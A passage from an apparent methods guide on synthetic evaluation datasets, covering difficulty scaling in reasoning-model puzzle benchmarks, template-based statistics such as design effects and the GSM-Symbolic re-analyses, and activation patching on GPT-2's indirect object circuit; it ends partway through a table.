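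If the model scores only 60% with invented names and one move, the wording or the instructions are the likely problem, and the researcher should fix those before drawing conclusions about tracking. If it scores equally low on four-move stories with familiar and invented names, the results suggest that the number of moves is the problem. A higher score with invented names would suggest that the model's knowledge of the familiar names is interfering, as in SynthWorlds. In tests that alter rules instead of names, a simple question like the one about the next whole number can serve as the easy level.

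All four groups of stories come from the same generator, so this comparison can't show whether the model has trained on the generator itself. Checking for that still requires a second generator.

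## Setting difficulty without testing something else

A generator can usually make its items harder by raising one number, such as the steps in a proof, the objects in a story or the disks in a puzzle. Researchers then look for where a model starts to fail. But raising that number often changes other things. Bigger puzzles need longer answers, which may exceed the model's output limit and give it more chances to make a mistake. Some bigger puzzles have no solution. Sampling every difficulty level equally often doesn't fix these problems.

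All of these problems came up in a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. (Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer.)

### The four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models these puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Size N | Shortest solution |
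|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping forward | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless their own is there | Actor-agent pairs | 11 crossings for three pairs |
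| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

The model had to list every move. A program replayed the list and accepted any sequence that reached the goal without a single illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

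On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones accuracy fell to about zero for both. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an algorithm for the puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

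The 25 answers at each size are less evidence than they seem because they are repeated attempts at the same item. Tower of Hanoi has a fixed start and goal at each size, so there is only one item with eight disks. Even if all 25 answers are wrong, the model's true success rate on that item could be as high as 11%.

### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the design of the tests explained most of the failures. (Claude Opus did most of the writing.)

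The most serious mistake was in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, including those with six or more pairs, which have no solution with a boat that size. Every answer to those puzzles therefore scored zero, including a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible.

Lawsen's other main objection was that long Tower of Hanoi answers run into the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, N disks need roughly

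10 × (2^N − 1) tokens

This comes to 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. A limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 disks, and also 12 if the model writes the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer. It can't explain failures at eight or nine disks. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move, but readers pointed out that models don't do this.

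In the corrected comment, Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites an answer posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain incomplete lists, but not lists with illegal moves.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did very well, although listing every move would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures, and the program is a common textbook exercise that a model may have memorized. Knowing the procedure is also a different skill from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

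In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring program accepted any legal one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder in general, so a model that followed the instruction did more work than the score required. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### The replication and the response

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it 10 attempts at each size. They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, which for N pairs and a boat with k seats requires k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats.

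The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With four seats, the model can follow an easy routine of sending two pairs across and bringing one pair back until everyone has crossed. This keeps every actor with their own agent and moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. A boat with three seats can't hold two pairs, so the model has to search for one of the few sequences that never leave a forbidden group together.

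For Tower of Hanoi, the team asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one had ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which is good evidence that the output limit wasn't the main cause. Small slips adding up over many moves could still explain the failures, because a mistake in any one request ruined the attempt.

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix to the revised paper. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, explaining that six pairs need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle. They mainly argued that the models make mistakes long before any limit matters. The first wrong move typically comes at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks. Most models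 already fail River Crossing at three pairs.

They also tested whether random picks caused the failures. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. With this setting, DeepSeek-R1 failed completely at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random picks. Unlucky picks are therefore not the main cause, but the model can still make mistakes, since the most probable token may be wrong.

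To show that Tower of Hanoi was not a special case, they also supplied an algorithm for Checker Jumping, which again made little difference. But that algorithm is a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it must work through many more steps than the solution contains, so the result is weak evidence that models can't follow a simple procedure.

### How small slips add up

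Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability p, regardless of what came before, and can't repair a mistake. Its chance of solving Tower of Hanoi in the fewest moves is

P(whole answer right) = p^(2^N − 1)

For ten disks and p = 0.999, this is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. Other cases look like this:

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
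| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of finishing without an error. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, its score falls from 77% with eight disks to under 2% with 12, although its accuracy on each move is unchanged. A sharp fall in whole-answer accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model stops reasoning at a certain puzzle size.

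The calculation assumes a constant slip rate, but the Apple results don't fit that assumption. If the first error with eight disks comes at move 40 on average, the slip rate is about 2.5% per move. A model with that rate would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Something about the larger puzzle makes each move less reliable.

One possibility is that errors build up as the text gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, always used ten disks, gave the model a simple rule for choosing each move, and asked for only the first c moves. As c grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore fail on long answers even when it has nothing to plan. (The disks in play still increase with c, because the first 31 moves involve only the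 five smallest.)

Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula with independent slips fitted their data badly. They propose that small errors in the model's attention accumulate until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that reflects how many kinds of wrong token are plausible. If q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

Suppose a model scores 90% on answers that are 100 moves long. If its errors were independent, it would score 81% on 200 moves and 66% on 400. This formula instead predicts 44% and 13%. Accuracy can therefore fall much more steeply than independent errors would imply, even if the way the model works doesn't change. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, but a good fit with two adjustable parameters doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause.

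If slips vary randomly from one attempt to the next, asking several times should remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system made a separate request for each move and repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead. If one wrong answer competes with the right one, then

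P(move right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, about one move in 100 million goes wrong, and the chance of finishing all 20 disks is about 99%. But the system had already divided the task into single moves, so its success doesn't show that a model could manage such a long task by itself.

Voting doesn't work if the model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, also asked for one move at a time and supplied a strategy. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. The model usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new board. Larger boards therefore partly tested copying long runs of the same letter. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to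 avoid this, but haven't tested it.

These are GPT-5.2's success rates (%) over 50 runs, at a low reasoning setting:

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request per move | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| With voting | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| With voting and looking ahead | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

In the last row, whenever the answers for a move disagreed, the model wrote eight moves at a time from the current and the previous position, and the system took votes from those. With ordinary voting, 16 checkers were easy but 15 were impossible, so particular board positions caused the failures, rather than a limit on the size the model could handle.

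### What remains of the original finding

The River Crossing results for six or more pairs can't be used as evidence of the models' ability. The output limit doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures at eight to ten disks, but these are at least partly failures to carry out a long procedure accurately, so they don't show that the models couldn't work out what to do.

River Crossing with three pairs is better evidence of a reasoning problem. A model that got each crossing right 99% of the time would finish all 11 crossings in about 90% of attempts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule at about the fourth. Not all models fail this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the puzzles that use a two-seat boat, which can have at most three pairs.

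More recent models get further, but their accuracy still falls sharply as puzzles get harder. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the items and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Both stayed reliable on River Crossing, while the other four often failed from the second level on. On Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. The paper describes the levels in general terms, such as "long-horizon planning", so its results are hard to compare with Apple's. It also doesn't mention checking that the River Crossing puzzles had solutions. The newest of these models date from around the end of 2025, so the results don't show what the best models can do now.

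Utsho and colleagues expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to collapse abruptly, so they took the sharp drops as a sign of pattern matching. But a model that follows the right procedure and makes errors at a constant rate also shows a sharp drop on Tower of Hanoi, as a formula in their paper predicts.

### Checks when raising the difficulty

Before an item enters the dataset, a search program should confirm that it has a solution. River Crossing with six pairs has at most 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements of people and boat, which a laptop can search in well under a second. The search also finds the shortest solution, so the researcher can estimate how many tokens the answer needs and leave out puzzle sizes whose answers come near the output limit. Puzzles too large to search need a proof that a solution exists, like the rule for seats and pairs. To test whether models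 recognise impossible puzzles, the researcher should put them in a separate set, with a prompt that allows "no solution" as an answer.

The scoring program should record where the first wrong move occurs, and count illegal moves separately from lists that stop early or hit the token limit. This gives an estimate of the slip rate:

slip rate = attempts with a wrong move / moves made up to and including the first wrong one

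Suppose a model makes 25 attempts at eight disks. Five succeed in 255 moves each, and 20 go wrong, at move 100 on average. The slip rate per move is 20 / (5 × 255 + 20 × 100), or about 0.6%. At the same rate, the model would solve nine disks about 4% of the time, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 25 attempts. The slip rate is more informative, because if it jumps to 2% at nine disks, the larger puzzle is harder for some reason other than having more moves.

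Researchers can also vary the length of the answer separately from the size of the puzzle. For Tower of Hanoi, the generator can show the model a position partway through the solution and another one 31 moves later, and ask for the moves in between. The answer is then 31 moves long whether the puzzle has five, eight or ten disks. With eight disks, this also produces 225 different, though overlapping, items instead of one.

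A puzzle test is more informative if it asks for a program that generates the moves as well as the list of moves itself. A model that writes a correct program but an incorrect list can produce the procedure but fails to carry it out. To make sure the model isn't just reproducing a textbook program, the researcher can start the puzzle from an irregular position.

The box dataset avoids some of these problems, because every story has an answer and the answer is always the name of one box. But the model can still make a mistake at each move of the apple. If it handles one move correctly 98% of the time, the expected score for four moves is 0.98^4, or about 92%. A score of 75% would therefore suggest that longer chains cause extra difficulty, but a score near 92% would not.

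## Deciding how many templates to use and analysing the scores

A generator can fill one template with thousands of different names and numbers, so a researcher can build a very large test from very few templates. But the extra items add less information than their number suggests. If a model misreads "twice as many as on Friday" in one of 50 versions of a question, it will probably misread it in the others too, so the 50 wrong answers largely reflect the same mistake.

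### How many items a test is really worth

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, borrows their correction, which the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective items = total items / design effect

Here m is the number of items per template, and r is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same template. If r is 0, knowing whether a model solved one item doesn't help predict whether it will solve another from the same template. If r is 1, the model solves either all of a template's items or none of them.

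If a dataset has 5,000 items from 100 templates (m = 50) and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 items are worth about 196 independent ones. If the model scores 80%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 196), or 2.9 points. A researcher who treats all 5,000 items as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points and report that the true score lies between 79% and 81%, when it could plausibly be 75% or 85%.

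If every template has the same number of items, the researcher can get the right standard error without knowing r by averaging the scores within each template and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that also works for groups of unequal size, and applies it to Anthropic's models on existing tests. Accounting for the groups multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, by 1.88 on a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, and by only 1.10 on a third test, which measures reading comprehension.

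All this assumes that the claim goes beyond the 100 templates, since hardly anyone is interested only in those. If the claim is only about those templates, they are not a sample from a larger set, and the standard error in the example is just 0.4 points.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 about experiments on people. Suppose that volunteers read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A statistical test that allows only for differences between people can show that other volunteers would also read these nouns faster, but not that people read nouns faster in general, because these 20 may happen to be short. Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A few years later, Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many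 false positives as intended.

Later critics thought psychologists had applied Clark's argument too widely. Their main objection, which Schuurman (2011) summarises, is that the bias mostly disappears when researchers carefully match the items in the two conditions. Templates make matching easy, because a researcher can compare two versions of the same question.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates to test whether language models reason about maths or reproduce solutions they have seen. They picked 100 questions at random from the test set of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths questions. In one, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62. The task is to work out how many balls were in the tube.

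The team turned each question into a template by replacing the names and numbers with variables, giving each variable a range, and adding conditions to keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number of toys. A program drew 50 variants from each template, which made 50 tests of 100 questions each. One variant of the toy question has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238. The team read 10 variants of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

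They tested 25 models, including small open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every model saw eight worked examples first and wrote out its reasoning. The team also made versions with one or two extra clauses that add to the calculation, and a version with a clause that is meant to be irrelevant. These are some of the scores (%):

| Model | Original 100 questions | Variants | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
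|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation above the average of the 50 new tests. Scores fell less when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also concluded that current models probably can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

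### The first criticism and the reply

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, checked whether chance could explain the drops. They first tested each of the 25 models separately. Only three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better, where "significantly" means that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They then tested seven models together, one from each family, and found weak evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047 using the largest model in each family, p = 0.078 using the smallest).

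Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the spread between the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning, since Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst results were about 15 points apart. Ivanova and colleagues replied that a spread of this size is normal. If Phi-3.5-mini had an independent 82.1% chance of solving each question, its scores on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.4 observed.

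They also found that the published template for the toy question could never produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls, because the template's total ranges from 100 to 500 and its number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. Using a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, although it comes from a single template.

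In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They had compared the 50 test scores with the score on the original questions, treating the original score as exact, and on that basis the drop was significant for most models. They also objected to modelling each of a reasoner's answers as the toss of a weighted coin. They argued that a student who understands a question should solve it whatever names it uses, and that one who doesn't should always fail. Gemma2-9b solved some versions of a question and failed others, even when only the names changed.

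The point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't justify the claim about the drop. The score on the original questions comes from only 100 answers, so it also has chance error, which their test leaves out. The ideal student they describe has r = 1, so 5,000 items would give exactly as much information about that student as 100.

### The re-analysis with a mixed model

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again, which gave them a result for every question. They could then use a mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates the effect of interest while allowing each template its own difficulty. They fitted this formula separately for each language model:

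Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)

The left side is whether the answer was right. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. "Id" is the template, and the term (1 | Id) gives each template its own starting level, known as a random effect. Written out in full, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u(t)

where p is the chance of a right answer, a is the level for an average template, and u(t) is how much easier or harder template t is than average. The model assumes that the values of u(t) follow a bell curve, as they would if the templates were a random sample. The number to look at is e^b, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a right answer are half as high for the variants, so a question that a model solves half the time becomes one that it solves a third of the time.

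The second formula adds the size of the numbers in the question:

Correct ~ Variant + γc + (1 | Id)

To get γ, Długosz and colleagues take the base-10 logarithm of every whole number written in digits and add the results:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

γc is γ minus its average over all the questions. Each extra digit in a number adds one to γ. For the original toy question, γ is log₁₀(31) + log₁₀(8) + log₁₀(9) + log₁₀(62), or about 5.1. For the variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238, it is about 7.4. If the variants are harder only because their numbers are larger, the second formula should assign the drop to γ and leave an odds ratio near 1 for "Variant".

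To judge significance, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and refitted the formula. They did this 2,000 times. Drawing whole templates instead of single questions keeps related items together.

Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants:

| Model | Original questions | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for γ | Still significant? |
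|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
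| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

With 20 tests, about one model would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

The new run also casts doubt on some of the original scores. The largest drop in Mirzadeh and colleagues' results was Gemma-7b's, from 50.0% on the original questions to 25.6% on the variants. But their table also gives 25.6% for the instruction-tuned version, which scored only 33.0% on the original questions, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. In the new run, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the variants. The two Llama models in the original table also share a score, and one of them was the model that seemed to do better on the variants.

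#### What the eight significant drops do and don't show

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 12 models had no drop. In the new run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. The test was too weak to confirm drops of that size, because each template has 50 variants but only one original question. If r = 0.5 and a model scores around 80%, the standard error of the drop is about

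√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 + 1/50) / 100) = 2.9 points

so only drops of about 6 points or more can reach significance. Every significant drop in the new run was in fact at least 6.8 points. With a million variants per template, the standard error would still be 2.8. Only more original questions would help, and GSM8K's test set has over 1,200 that the team didn't use.

Długosz and colleagues are right that the variants have larger numbers. They compared the two sets of numbers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the point where the shares of numbers below it differ most. The gap there was 12 percentage points. They correctly say that this shift accounts for the significance of the drop in half of the eight models, but this is easy to misread, because a drop can stop being significant while hardly getting smaller. For gemma-2b, allowing for γ moved the odds ratio only from 0.42 to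 0.49. On the formula's logarithmic scale, γ explains about half of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and only about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it.

On the other hand, γ may understate the problem with arithmetic. It ignores fractions and decimals, and it doesn't distinguish an easy sum from a hard division. It explains about a fifth of the drop for phi-2, but the drop disappeared when phi-2 wrote a short Python program for each question and a computer ran it. With this method, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the variants. This suggests that phi-2 usually chose the right calculations but made mistakes in carrying them out.

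Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection. They said they needed slightly wider ranges to get 50 valid variants per template, and showed that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. That fits the new results for gemma-2-9b, whose odds ratio did not improve when the formula allowed for γ. But they checked only two models, both among the better open ones, and larger numbers mostly hurt the weaker models.

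The wording of the prompt also mattered. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats. In some cases this was because the score on the original questions fell. Phi-3.5-mini scored 87.0% on them with the usual worked examples but 73.0% after a simple rewording of the solutions, about the same as its 72.8% on the variants. The model may have seen these questions in training together with the usual prompt, and so done especially well when both were familiar.

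These results provide little evidence about stronger models. The re-analysis covers no OpenAI models, nothing above 27 billion parameters, and nothing newer than the original study. Its scores also differ from the original scores by up to 27 points, probably because Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't record the exact model versions they used.

### Irrelevant clauses

Długosz and colleagues left out the questions with an irrelevant clause, and those questions produced by far the largest drops in accuracy. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original questions to 18.0% on the ones with an irrelevant clause. Showing the models eight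 solved versions of the same question without the clause made little difference for most of them.

Chance can't explain drops this large, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that they were significant for all 25 models. It's unclear whether the models were wrong to use the clause. People who write maths questions rarely mention small kiwis for no reason, so a reader might think the small ones shouldn't be counted.

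*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this in March 2026. Apple never released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 variants. GPT-5.5 checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. It rejected, for example, a remark that an item had cost €12 the month before, because a reader could take either price as correct. With all the clauses included, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as in the original study. With only the 117 approved clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

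So ambiguity probably caused much of the original drop, but not necessarily all of it. A second auditing model kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so it isn't always clear whether a clause is irrelevant or ambiguous, though the drop vanished with either selection. Filtering with a model may also have removed the clauses that mislead models most, as Tang and Qu found when models checked grammar items. Some of the original failures also look like plain mistakes. For example, o1-preview took 10% off when a question gave today's prices, asked what Liam should pay now, and added that prices were 10% lower last year.

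### More templates or more variants

These are the standard errors for 1,000 items at 80% accuracy and r = 0.5:

| Templates | Variants of each | Effective items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 39 | 6.4 points |
| 50 | 20 | 95 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

With 100 templates, increasing the variants per template from 10 to 50 adds 4,000 items but lowers the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.9 points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used 10 variants of each template to save computing time, with almost no loss of precision.

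Templates cost more than variants, though, because somebody has to write and check them. For a fixed budget, the number of variants per template that gives the smallest standard error is

m = √( (cost of a template / cost of an item) × (1 − r) / r )

If a template costs $30 in labour and running one item costs 5 cents, then with r = 0.5 the best number of items per template is √600, or about 24. If each item costs $1, because a reasoning model produces long outputs or the test is run on many models, the best number is about 5.

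The researcher can estimate r from a pilot. If the items form several tests with one variant of each template, and T is the number of templates, then

r = 1 − (variance of the test scores) / (p(1 − p) / T)

For phi-2 in the re-analysis, p was 0.397 and the standard deviation over the 50 tests was 3.39 points, compared with the 4.89 expected for independent items. So r = 1 − (3.39 / 4.89)² = 0.52. The same calculation for all 20 models gives values between 0.2 and 0.7, with a median of 0.5. r could be very different for a new dataset, since it will be higher for templates that vary only the names than for templates that also change the structure.

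Extra variants are worth adding when the claim is about consistency, such as that a model solves some versions of a question but not others. They also help separate the effects of features that vary within a template, such as the size of the numbers. For the average score, adding templates should take priority over adding variants until there are at least 50 templates. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction, because the standard error tends to be too small with fewer. For smaller sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that estimates each group's success rate and the overall rate together.

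When several models take the same test, the analysis should compare them item by item, because they tend to get the same items wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) did this for six small models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. A mixed-effects model with a random effect for subject alone gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 1.30. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles grouped items and this correction, and can calculate how many items a study will need.

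The box dataset has 1,200 items, 50 for each of 24 combinations of features. It is better to write 50 story templates and use each one once in every combination than to take the easier route of drawing many variants from two or three templates. Using every template in every combination means that each comparison, such as one move against four, is between stories that share a template, so a few unusually easy templates can't favour one side.

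## Building prompt pairs to locate a skill inside a model

A score measures how often a model gets the items right, but not which parts of the model produce the right answers. To find those parts, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in the information the skill needs, and copy activity from one run into the other. The choice of the second prompt strongly affects which parts they can find.

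The most studied example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

### Activation patching, step by step

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, then converts these numbers into probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a chosen wrong answer's logit, here Mary's minus John's. A difference of 3 means Mary is e³, or about 20, times as likely as John. At 0 the two are equally likely, and at −3 John is about 20 times as likely as Mary.

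Activation patching takes three runs. The numbers here are illustrative:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt, and the researcher saves the activity of every component. The logit difference is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now John, so the logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.
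3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one attention head's output with its saved output from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from there. The logit difference is now 0.

The share of the effect that this one head recovers is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5

The researcher repeats the third run for every head and averages the results over many pairs. The shares need not add up to 1, because one head may only pass on what another has computed.

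Accuracy would be a poor substitute for the logit difference. If the patched value were −1, the head would have recovered a third of the effect, but the model would still answer "John", so accuracy would not change. The logit difference can mislead too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a patch that merely damages the model also pushes the value from −3 towards 0, since a damaged model has no strong preference. For this reason, it is worth checking that the logit for Mary went up as well as that the logit for John went down.

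Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activity into the clean run to see what breaks the right answer, and the results can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random words. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run at either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so this direction finds both. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run restores the answer only at the neuron, because the neuron needs "Peace" as well as the head's output, and the corrupted prompt doesn't contain that word.

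When two heads do the same job and either is enough, the results are reversed. Breaking one head changes nothing, while restoring either one brings the answer back. Testing in both directions reduces the risk of overlooking components of either kind.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, so it doesn't need a matching prompt. Setting the output to zero is crude because later layers may rely on the component's usual level of activity. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate answers, recommends zero ablation only when no prompt pair is available. Using the average keeps the usual level and removes only what varies across the averaged prompts, so this method also depends on the dataset.

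### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the circuit (the small set of components and connections) that handles indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The generator filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

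The team worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on. For this they used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects alone. Their corrupted prompts had three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They ended up with 26 heads of seven types:

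| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
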